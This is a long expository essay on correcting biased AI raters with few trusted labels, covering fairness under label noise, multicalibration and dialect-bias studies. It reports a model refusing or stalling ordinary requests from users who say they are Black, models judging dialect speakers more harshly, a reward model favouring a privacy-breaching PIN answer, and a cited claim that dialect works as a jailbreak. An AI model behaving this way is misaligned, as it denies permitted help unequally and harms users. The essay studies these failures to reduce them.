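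In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could test a value of ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides some evidence. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then reduce it slightly, though he said this option was not "amazing". This would choose ε by what keeps the system useful, and human error could be higher than that value. Dai also worried that the answers relevant to any one claim may be such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob could replace every one of them and defeat even a true claim.

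### What better labels cost

Having several annotators label each item can remove independent mistakes, but not shared ones. If three people each mislabel 10% of items independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If all three mislabel the same 8% of items and each independently mislabels about 2% of the rest, the majority is still wrong on about 8.1%. With three votes per item, a budget of 200 labels also covers only about 67 items, which raises the standard error of the human average in the running example from 3.4 to 5.8 points.

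Developers can measure human error directly by mixing items with known answers, or "golden questions", into the items people label and counting the mistakes. To estimate a 10% rate of wrongly passing bad answers to within about six points, they need around 100 answers known to be bad. These should be as difficult and as persuasive as the real ones. Arithmetic questions, for example, would show whether someone is paying attention, but not whether a polished essay misleads them.

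Asking people only questions they can easily answer improves the labels but makes the sample less representative. If the AI rater errs mostly on hard items, the gap between its ratings and the human labels on easy items will understate its overall error. It is better to keep the random sample and have some of its items labeled again more carefully, either by experts or by people with more time and access to sources. The difference between the quick and careful labels then shows how biased the quick ones are, provided that the careful ones are better.

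An AI assistant could reduce the work of careful checking, but it may also influence the verdict. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in protocols meant to help people check more capable models. If the assistant has the same weaknesses as the AI rater, people who rely on it will repeat the rater's mistakes. The measured gap between the human labels and the rater's would then shrink, and the correction would remove less of the rater's bias.

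## Does correcting the average correct the errors against each group?

Correcting the average can leave the errors against particular groups in place, and can even make one of them larger. Suppose an AI rater scores answers from 0 to 1. Group A, perhaps the speakers of one dialect, wrote 90% of the answers, and the rater scores them 0.05 too high. Group B wrote the other 10%, and the rater scores them 0.20 too low. The average error is

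0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.025,

so residual correction subtracts 0.025 from every score.

| | Group A | Group B | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error before correction | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.025 |
| Error after correction | +0.025 | −0.225 | 0 |

The correction makes the overall average exactly right but moves group B's scores further from the truth. The two groups' errors differ by 0.25 in both rows because the correction subtracts the same constant from every score. If the groups' answers are equally good, group A will appear 0.25 better with or without the correction.

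An overall check would probably miss this. If the gap between AI and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.45 within each group, 200 random trusted labels measure the average gap to within about 0.06, which is too imprecise to distinguish an average error of 0.025 from zero.

### What a correction for each group costs

Measuring each group's gap and subtracting it separately would remove both errors. But only about 20 of 200 random trusted labels come from group B, so the margin of error on B's gap is 1.96 × 0.45/√20, or about ±0.20. That margin is as large as the error itself, so the developers would have only an even chance of finding a statistically significant bias. Narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about 310 labels from group B, which means labelling about 3,100 answers under random sampling.

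Stratified sampling is cheaper. The developers decide in advance how many labels to collect from each group, then choose answers at random from that group. To estimate the overall average, they weight the groups by size, as they did when labelling uncertain answers more often.

| Labels from A and B | Margin for A | Margin for B | Margin for the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 and 20 | ±0.07 | ±0.20 | ±0.06 |
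| 100 and 100 | ±0.09 | ±0.09 | ±0.08 |
| 310 and 310 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |

Splitting the 200 labels evenly cuts B's margin of error by more than half but makes the overall average slightly less precise. The developers have to know which group each answer belongs to before anyone labels it, and the number of labels needed grows with the number of groups. Twenty separate groups would need about 6,200 labels for a margin of ±0.05 in each.

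With fewer labels, developers can borrow strength between groups by pulling each group's measured gap towards the average gap. The usual formula is

estimate = k × (gap measured in the group) + (1 − k) × (average gap), with k = τ²/(τ² + s²/n),

where n is the number of trusted labels from the group, s is the standard deviation of the gap within it (0.45 here), and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between groups. If τ is 0.10, then k is about 0.5 for a group with 20 labels and 0.94 for one with 310.

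Over many groups with 20 labels each, this reduces the typical error of the estimates from 0.10 to 0.07, but it increases the error for group B. If B's labels happen to show its true gap of −0.20, the formula gives about −0.09, and the corrected scores are still 0.11 too low. B's gap is unusually far from the average, so using data from groups that the rater treats well makes the formula underestimate the bias against B. Two groups are also too few to estimate τ.

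Labels from one group can also help correct errors against another if the errors have the same cause. If the rater marks B's answers down because they are shorter, all 200 labels help measure the effect of length, and correcting for length will help B. That correction won't help if the rater is reacting to the dialect itself.

### A classifier that only looks fair

Label noise is group-dependent when the rate of labelling errors differs between groups. If developers use such noisy labels both to train a classifier and to check its fairness, the check can fail too. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example in which all 400 items from group A are labelled correctly, but a quarter of the 600 items from group B are labelled wrongly. The fairness check compares the share of good items in each group that the classifier accepts (the true-positive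 rate).

| | A, recorded labels | B, recorded labels | A, true labels | B, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier without a fairness constraint | 100% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Best classifier with equal rates on the recorded labels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

Without the constraint, the classifier does treat group B worse, but the recorded labels make the difference look larger than it is. Bad items from B are labelled as good in 75 cases, so each time the classifier correctly rejects one of them, the check counts it as a mistake.

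With the constraint, the classifier looks perfectly fair, but it now accepts a smaller share of A's good items than of B's. Based on the counts in the example, the constraint leaves the classifier's accuracy on B unchanged at 83% and lowers its accuracy on A from 100% to 50%. An AI rater that makes more mistakes on one group could mislead developers in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also prove a more general result about two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has labels flipped at random. A classifier can have the same true-positive rate on the recorded labels in both groups only if it accepts good and bad items equally often, which makes it useless. Some items recorded as good in the noisy group are bad, so any classifier that can tell good from bad will seem to reject too many good items there.

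In one test on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, 30% of the women's labels were flipped. Requiring equal true-positive rates for men and women then reduced accuracy for women from 91.6% to 88.3%. Accuracy for men, whose labels were unchanged, fell further, from 80.4% to 73.0%.

### Using each group's error rates

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is a loss correction with separate error rates for each group. Let ε⁺ be the share of the group's good items with the label "bad", and ε⁻ the share of its bad items with the label "good". For an item labelled good, the loss becomes

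[(1 − ε⁻) L(good) − ε⁺ L(bad)] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻),

where L(good) and L(bad) are the ordinary losses for the two labels. For an item labelled bad, the two labels and the two error rates swap places. The corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels on average, provided that errors within a group depend only on the true label. A second method, group-weighted peer loss, needs only the denominator for each group if good and bad items are equally common. This is Youden's J again.

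The fairness check also needs correcting, and the Rogan-Gladen formula can do this. In the example, the constrained classifier accepts 200 items from group B, 150 of them labeled "good". Since a quarter of good items are labeled bad and a quarter of bad items are labeled good, the number of accepted items that are actually good is (150 − 0.25 × 200)/0.5, or 200. The same calculation gives 300 good items in the whole group, so the true-positive rate is 200/300, or 67%, as in the table.

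Wang and colleagues use a different formula for this step. It multiplies the true-positive rate on the recorded labels by 1 − ε⁺ and adds ε⁺ times the false-positive rate on those labels. In their example, this gives 42% for group B instead of 67%, so the classifier would seem to favour A when it actually favours B. The formula assumes that among items with the same recorded label, the classifier accepts good and bad ones equally often, but a useful classifier accepts good ones more often. This affects the corrected fairness constraints, which depend on the formula, but not the corrected loss.

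The methods still reduced unfairness in most of their tests, which randomly flipped labels at a different rate for each group. On rearrest data with four groups defined by race and gender, correction reduced the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates from 12.9 points to between 0.9 and 2.5. But on a set of only 1,000 credit records, the corrected loss increased the difference from 2.7 points to more than 11.

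Correcting labels that don't need it can also do harm. When the researchers applied their methods to the Adult data without adding any errors, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% with the corrected loss and 81.2% with peer loss. The difference between groups rose from 0.5 points to 3.5 with the corrected loss and 3.8 with peer loss.

The correction therefore depends on the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier on the noisy labels and comparing those labels with its confident predictions. Like other substitutes for trusted labels, this method works better for random flips than for an AI rater's systematic errors. Trusted labels avoid that problem, but a small set contains few from each group. If group B has 20 trusted labels, ten good and ten bad, each error rate is estimated from only ten labels, so an estimate of 25% has a margin of error of about ±27 percentage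 points.

### Restoring labels without restoring fairness

Another option is to find the wrong labels and change them before training. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six ways of doing this, none of which uses trusted labels. In standard datasets, they chose a feature to define a "protected" group and changed labels in that group's favour. In some tests they also changed labels against everyone else. They then corrected the labels with each method, trained a classifier and measured its fairness.

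The method that restored the most original labels barely improved fairness. It looks for items where many models disagree with the label, and a classifier trained on its corrected labels performed much like one trained on the uncorrected labels. A method can get most labels right and still leave many of the errors that correlate with group membership.

Relabeling items according to clusters of similar items reduced discrimination the most but made the classifier less accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that two groups can have similar false-positive rates because both rates are high. A hybrid method, which relabels a doubtful item only when two very different models agree on the new label, gave the best compromise between accuracy and reduced discrimination. The protected groups were arbitrary and the errors artificial, so the ranking of the methods might not hold for real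 discrimination.

*Fair-OBNC*, a follow-up by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), added a fairness target to the method that had restored the most labels. The new version changes a label only if doing so brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. The researchers tested it on bank account applications, after relabelling 20% of the honest applications from people aged 50 or over as "fraud". After correction, 11.3% of the honest applications from this age group still had the wrong label.

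The method also introduced new mistakes. Among younger applicants, whose labels had all been correct, it labeled 3.8% of the honest applications "fraud". Among older applicants, 24% of the real frauds had become "honest". These figures are averages over 50 settings of the method, and some settings would do better, but they show that a method can make labels more equal by adding errors to the group that had none. Equal shares were the right target in this test because the researchers had made fraud equally common in both groups. With real data, developers would need trusted labels from each group to know whether fraud was equally common.

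### Multicalibration

A rater that gives probabilities is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives the first of two answers a 70% chance of being better, people should prefer that answer 70% of the time. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap.

The average prediction for a group must also be right at each level of confidence, because errors within a group can cancel. Suppose that in every comparison, 60% of people in group B prefer the first answer, but the rater predicts 80% in half the comparisons and 40% in the rest. Its average prediction of 60% is right, but each individual prediction is wrong by 20 points.

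Formally, let f be the rater's probability that the first answer is better, and let Y be 1 if people prefer it and 0 if they don't. For every group g and every band of confidence I, multicalibration requires that

| E[ (Y − f) × 1(item is in g and f is in I) ] | ≤ α × √( E[ f(1 − f) × 1(item is in g) ] ),

where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is the group's total error at that level of confidence, as an average over all items. The right side allows for the random variation expected in a group of that size, and a smaller α makes the requirement stricter.

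This requirement is weaker for small groups. Dividing both sides by a group's share of the items gives the average error within that group. If the rater's probabilities are all near 50% and there is a single band of confidence, a group with a share p of the items can have an average error of up to 0.5α/√p. The limit is about 0.5α for a group with 90% of the items, 1.6α for 10% and 5α for 1%.

### Finding groups that nobody named

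*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), published in October, applies multicalibration to AI raters. Its method, CaLLM, can find groups with leftover error without a list of them:

1. The AI rater gives the probability that the first of two answers is better.
2. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the result to between 4 and 32 numbers.
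3. An algorithm searches these numbers, together with the rater's probability, for regions where the probability differs from human preferences. It adjusts the probabilities there and repeats the search.

Unlike residual correction, CaLLM can change which answer wins, because an adjustment can move a probability across 50%. These reversals improve the rater if the corrected probabilities are accurate. For example, if CaLLM correctly raises the probability that the first answer is better from below 50% to 60%, people agree with the new verdict 60% of the time and with the old one 40% of the time.

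The experiments used five sets of comparisons, with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the rater. The groups depended on the order of the answers, their relative length, and whether either came from the rater's own family of models. To measure the error in a group, the researchers sorted its comparisons by the rater's probability, added up the gaps between probabilities and human labels, and took the widest swing in the running total. The table shows the error for the worst length group:

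| Dataset | Human labels for calibration | Uncorrected | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety questions) | About 59,000 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Arena (public votes) | About 43,000 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| PPE (votes in several languages) | About 8,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| RewardBench (mixed tasks) | About 2,400 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench (80 questions) | About 570 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

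Specifying which groups CaLLM should protect reduced the length error further on every dataset. CaLLM also reduced the errors for position and model family, by medians of about 64% and 46%. It did better than four existing methods in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The three exceptions were on RewardBench and MT-Bench, the two smallest datasets.

Platt scaling is a more direct comparison, since it uses the same human labels to adjust all the probabilities with a single formula. CaLLM left less group-level error than Platt scaling in all 14 cases and was also more accurate. On the safety questions, the uncorrected rater agreed with people 63% of the time, Platt scaling raised this to 64%, and CaLLM raised it to 69%. This is good evidence that correcting by group reduces errors that one overall correction can't, at least with tens of thousands of human labels.

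However, the comparison leaves out a model trained on the human labels alone, which was the control that mattered earlier. With 59,000 labels and the embeddings of the answers, such a model might predict human preferences well without the AI rater.

The results are much weaker for small trusted sets. With about 570 labels on MT-Bench, CaLLM reduced the length error by only a sixth and barely reduced the model-family error. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because the measure is never zero in a small sample. The researchers also report that CaLLM left no strong evidence of bias in 12 of the 14 cases. However, their test counts a bias only if chance would produce it less than once in 100,000 tries, and even the uncorrected rater passed it on MT-Bench.

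### What the representation doesn't show

CaLLM can correct only errors that appear in its compressed embeddings. Its main theorem bounds the error left in a group that nobody specified. Part of that bound is how much of the rater's error the embeddings miss multiplied by how much of the group's membership they miss, so this part is small if either is close to zero. On the safety questions, for example, the embeddings did not indicate which position group a comparison belonged to, but CaLLM still reduced the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%.

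Correcting the average can leave a large bias against one group. Suppose a rater always predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer the first answer, while people actually prefer it in 70% of group B's comparisons and about 48% of the rest. If B makes up a tenth of the data, the rater is calibrated overall but 20 percentage points too low for B. If the embeddings don't distinguish B's comparisons from the others, no adjustment based on the embeddings can remove this error.

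The choice of embedding therefore matters. When the researchers replaced the rater's embeddings with those of a small separate model, the length error increased on all five datasets. Naming the groups avoids this weakness because the algorithm then receives each comparison's group directly. The theorem's limit for a named group does not depend on the embeddings, though it is still looser for rare groups.

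None of the named groups in these experiments were groups of people. The researchers also tested 1,000 unnamed groups, and CaLLM reduced the error in those groups by a median of 52%. But they formed the groups using embeddings from the same model CaLLM uses, so these groups were probably easier for CaLLM to detect than a group defined by something the embeddings miss. A bias against people who write their questions in a particular dialect could be especially hard to find, because the two answers being compared respond to the same question, and subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of what the answers have in common.

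Searching for unknown groups also takes more labels than checking a few named ones. In the opening example, 20 labels measure a group's error to within ±0.20. If an algorithm searched 1,000 groups of that size and the rater had no bias against any of them, about 50 would still show an error of at least 0.20 by chance. Developers with a few hundred trusted labels are more likely to correct group-level bias if they choose a few groups in advance and collect enough labels from each.

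## Is group bias removed from the model or only hidden?

Correcting the errors against a group can make its scores right on average without removing the bias from the AI rater. Residual correction and CaLLM adjust the rater's outputs, so the model that produces them stays the same. Training on corrected labels does change a model, but the model may learn to avoid bias only in situations like those in the training data. A bias is gone, and not just hidden, if three things are true:

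- It does not appear when a text only implies the group, for instance through a dialect.
- Nobody can recover it from the model's internal representations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a text.
- It does not return after further training or in another task.

Suppose again that an AI rater scores group B's answers 0.20 too low, and that half of the group's members mention their group. If developers add 0.20 to those members' scores, they remove the error for that half. The other half, whose writing only implies their group, still get scores that are 0.20 too low. If the developers also use these mentions to identify group B's answers when they check the correction, they will find no bias.

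### When a text only implies the group

Overt bias appears when a text names a group, and covert bias appears when the text only implies it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measured both in language models released up to 2023. The design comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into mainstream American English. They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to next words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". Both versions mean the same thing and neither mentions race, so any difference comes from the dialect. To measure overt bias, they asked the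 models about African Americans directly.

They then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's five strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: the prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: the prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

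The overt associations improved by 1.27 points. The covert ones improved by 0.12 points, which is not statistically significant. The margin of error on the covert change is nearly half a point, so human feedback may have improved the covert associations somewhat, but much less than the overt ones. The comparison covers only one pair of commercial models, which may have differed in other ways too.

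The covert associations also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in mainstream English. Larger models understood African American English better and showed less overt bias, but more covert bias.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers and the people who give feedback know about overt racism and train models to avoid it, but that few of them notice covert racism. If so, a small trusted set could miss it too. The set can correct covert racism only if it includes texts in the dialect and the people labelling them don't share the prejudice.

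### Newer models and side-by-side comparison

Newer models still show covert bias, and its size depends on how the texts are presented to the rater. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each model scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation.

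All three models generally favoured the mainstream version of a tweet when they scored each version separately, and the differences in scores usually grew when they saw both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's average effect size (the difference in scores between the two dialects divided by how much that difference varied) rose by 52%. In the side-by-side test, it gave the mainstream versions an average of 3.3 for articulation and the other versions 1.8.

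AI raters often produce preference labels by comparing two answers directly, so developers who check a rater's bias by having it score one answer at a time could underestimate the bias in those labels.

Naming the dialect in the side-by-side prompt increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that overt bias was weaker. However, Kondapally's prompts included tweets in the dialect as well as its name, while Hofmann and colleagues measured overt bias without any dialect text. Training may have led a model to describe a group favorably without leading it to judge that group's writing fairly.

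Users can also get worse treatment when they state their group than when their dialect implies it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 passages on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated a race or nationality, and in others the request was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. With dialect alone, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

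Most of the refusals that Haq and Saldías counted were indirect, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 of these to users who said they were Black, 116 to requests in African American English, and 95 to requests in mainstream English with no stated identity. Leaving out the identity therefore reduced these refusals about as much as using the dialect did. Haq and Saldías describe the dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets around safety filters, but the drop may simply come from not stating an identity.

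Answers to requests in dialect also scored slightly more negative on an automatic measure of how respectfully a text treats its subject. The wording of the requests may explain some of this difference, because each dialect had only one template and no native speaker wrote it. Still, Haq and Saldías show that checking for bias only when a group is stated, or only when it is implied, can give a misleading result.

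### Training a model to ignore dialect

Hofmann and colleagues tested general human-feedback training, which did not target dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tried a targeted method, counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. A rater is counterfactually fair if changing only the dialect of a text leaves its scores the same. Kondapally's team trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of each tweet the scores it had originally given the mainstream version.

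This reduced the average difference for half of the twelve traits when the model scored tweets separately. When the model compared the same tweets side by side, it reduced the difference for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and increased it for the other eight. The improvement therefore did not reliably carry over from separate scoring to side-by-side comparison.

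Even the results for separate scoring are uncertain. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the differences for both grew. The share of tweets the model refused to score also fell after fine-tuning, from 42% to about 5% for tweets in African American English and from 39% to about 3% for mainstream ones. Because the analysis excluded refusals, the results before and after fine-tuning may cover different tweets.

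The experiment did not use trusted labels. If the model's score for the mainstream version of a tweet was wrong, fine-tuning taught it to give both versions that wrong score. Developers with a small trusted set could use a human score as the target for both versions, so each label would provide two training examples. Kondapally and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that training for equal scores may produce "superficial alignment" that leaves the source of the bias in place.

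### Reward models that prefer mainstream English

Bias in a reward model can spread to any language model trained with it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They translated the prompts and responses into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, then measured how often the reward models still scored the better response higher.

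Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of about four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy on the original texts was about 78%, so the share of wrong choices rose from about 22% to 26%, an increase of nearly a fifth. In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, the reward model scored a refusal higher than a response that gave a PIN, but after translation it scored the response with the PIN higher.

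The models also gave lower scores to the translated responses. Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 scored a response in mainstream English higher than one in that dialect.

The reward models' preference for mainstream English may partly reflect unnatural machine translation. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six reward models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American English, and two had no clear preference. But most of those texts were tweets, and the models scored them without the prompt that developers normally include. Mire and colleagues therefore provide good evidence of bias on machine-translated text and much weaker evidence about natural dialect.

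If a reward model does have this preference, even a small difference in reward could change what a language model writes. Suppose a language model answers 20% of prompts in African American English in the same dialect, and the reward model scores those answers 0.1 lower than equally good answers in mainstream English. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum would divide the odds of a dialect answer by e (about 2.7), reducing the share of such answers from 20% to about 8%. Mire and colleagues did not train a language model on the scores, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

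It is also unclear how often the model should answer in dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. Trusted labels for this question should come from the people who will use the system, because other labellers can only guess what those users prefer. The lower accuracy is more clearly an error, provided that translation doesn't change which response is better.

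Developers can reuse a small trusted set to look for dialect bias if translation leaves the right answer unchanged. They can translate the labelled items, keep the human labels, and count how many of the rater's verdicts become wrong. If 10% of verdicts change between right and wrong, developers can measure the drop in accuracy to within about 4 points with 200 translated items. Two separate samples of 200 items, one in each dialect, would require twice as many labels and give a margin of about ±8 points. Even with translated items, 200 labels are barely enough to detect a drop of the size Mire and colleagues found.

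### Recovering bias from inside a model

A method can perform well on one measure of bias while leaving the bias recoverable in another form. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig* using word embeddings, which represent words with similar uses as similar lists of numbers. Embeddings can reflect stereotypes, for example by placing "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he" and "captain" closer to "he" than to "she".

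A debiasing method can adjust the numbers that represent words until "nurse", "receptionist", "captain" and "engineer" are each equally close to "he" and "she". This removes the bias by that measure, but if "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", a simple program can sort the words back into the two stereotyped groups. Gonen and Goldberg examined two debiasing methods and found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still contained information about these groups. They concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

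A test for bias in a language model's representations should check whether they connect African American English with a trait such as low intelligence when the meaning of the text is held fixed. Being able to recover the dialect from the representations is not evidence of bias, because a model has to recognise the dialect to understand it.

None of the dialect studies examined internal representations, but Kondapally and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the scores. For some traits, Llama 3.1 8B gave both versions of a tweet similar scores but different probabilities. Suppose a rater's most likely score for two texts is 3, but its next most likely score is 4 for the mainstream text and 2 for the other. The texts look equal if developers record only the most likely score, but the mainstream text scores higher if they average the possible scores by probability, as Lee and colleagues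 did to obtain AI feedback.

### Changing the labels instead of the training method

If the bias comes from the labels, correcting them may work better than trying to stop a model from learning it. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using 86,000 tweets that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They first tried automatic methods that left the labels unchanged. One method trained the main classifier alongside another that received only a tweet's estimated dialect, to make the main one rely on other features. The other methods trained on a third of the tweets, selected either by excluding those that simple classifiers got right or by how confidently a model learned their labels.

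The researchers then used GPT-3 to translate tweets in African American English into mainstream English. If a tweet was labeled "toxic" but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label to "harmless".

They tested the resulting classifiers in two ways. The first column of figures shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English from the original dataset. The others show how often it flagged tweets from a separate collection whose authors had reported their race:

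| Training method | Harmless dialect tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Racial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Second classifier for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| Third that excludes predictable tweets | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
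| Third with the most ambiguous labels | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 5.4 |
| Third with the hardest labels to learn | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Third with the easiest labels to learn | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 7.8 |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Training on the tweets with the hardest labels reduced false alarms on the original dataset from 16.8% to 13.7%, but the racial gap on the other tweets hardly changed. A developer who checked only the original dataset would have overestimated the improvement. Most of the other automatic methods did no better on the racial gap than training on a random third of the tweets.

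Changing the labels reduced the racial gap by about a third. The second collection had no toxicity labels, so Zhou and colleagues assumed that Black and white authors were equally likely to write toxic tweets. If they weren't, some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in toxicity, but that wouldn't explain why one method produced a smaller gap than another on the same tweets.

The changed labels were not trusted ones, because they depended on GPT-3's translations and on classifiers trained on the original, biased data. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84%. They warn against using this translation method in practice and recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect or experts in it to label tweets.

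The method changed only 954 labels, under 2% of the training data, which suggests that a few corrections in the right places can help. Finding those labels with a small trusted set would be difficult, because a random sample of 200 tweets would include only two or three. Developers could instead have people check a random 200 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that were labelled "toxic", which would include about 23 that the method relabelled. That might be enough to estimate how often the labels are wrong, but people would have to check many more tweets to correct most of the errors.

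### Whether fair behaviour is enough

One could argue that hidden bias doesn't matter as long as the model behaves fairly. A rater's internal associations affect people only through its scores, and a language model that learns from the rater is trained only on its labels. Finding a stereotype in the representations doesn't show that it changes any score. Correcting the scores is also easier than changing the representations, and changing them could make the rater worse at understanding the dialect.

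This argument is convincing when the task stays the same. If developers use a rater only to score essays one at a time, they can give it matched essays in two dialects, then measure and correct any difference in scores. It then matters little in practice whether someone could still find the bias inside the model, as long as the developers repeat the check when the essays or the rater change.

But the dialect and toxicity studies found bias in behaviour. The models in the hypothetical trials convicted more often when the defendant's text was in African American English. Fine-tuning on separate scores did not reliably reduce bias in side-by-side comparison, and fewer false alarms in one set of tweets did not mean a smaller racial gap in another. So someone who cares only about behaviour still has reason to test other tasks and text that implies a group without naming it. Looking at internal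 representations is most useful when developers can't test all the ways people will use the model.

None of these studies corrected an AI rater with a few hundred trusted labels and then looked for hidden bias, and none trained a supposedly corrected model further to see whether the bias returned. CaLLM used human labels to correct an AI rater, but its named groups were not groups of people.

A direct test could start with one AI rater and 200 trusted labels, half of them for texts in African American English. After correcting the rater with these labels, researchers would have it judge other matched texts, some stating the group and others implying it, separately and side by side. They would then train one language model on the corrected feedback and another on the original feedback, fine-tune both on an unrelated task, and repeat the measurements. Comparing these models with a third trained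 only on the 200 trusted labels would show whether the AI feedback had added bias.
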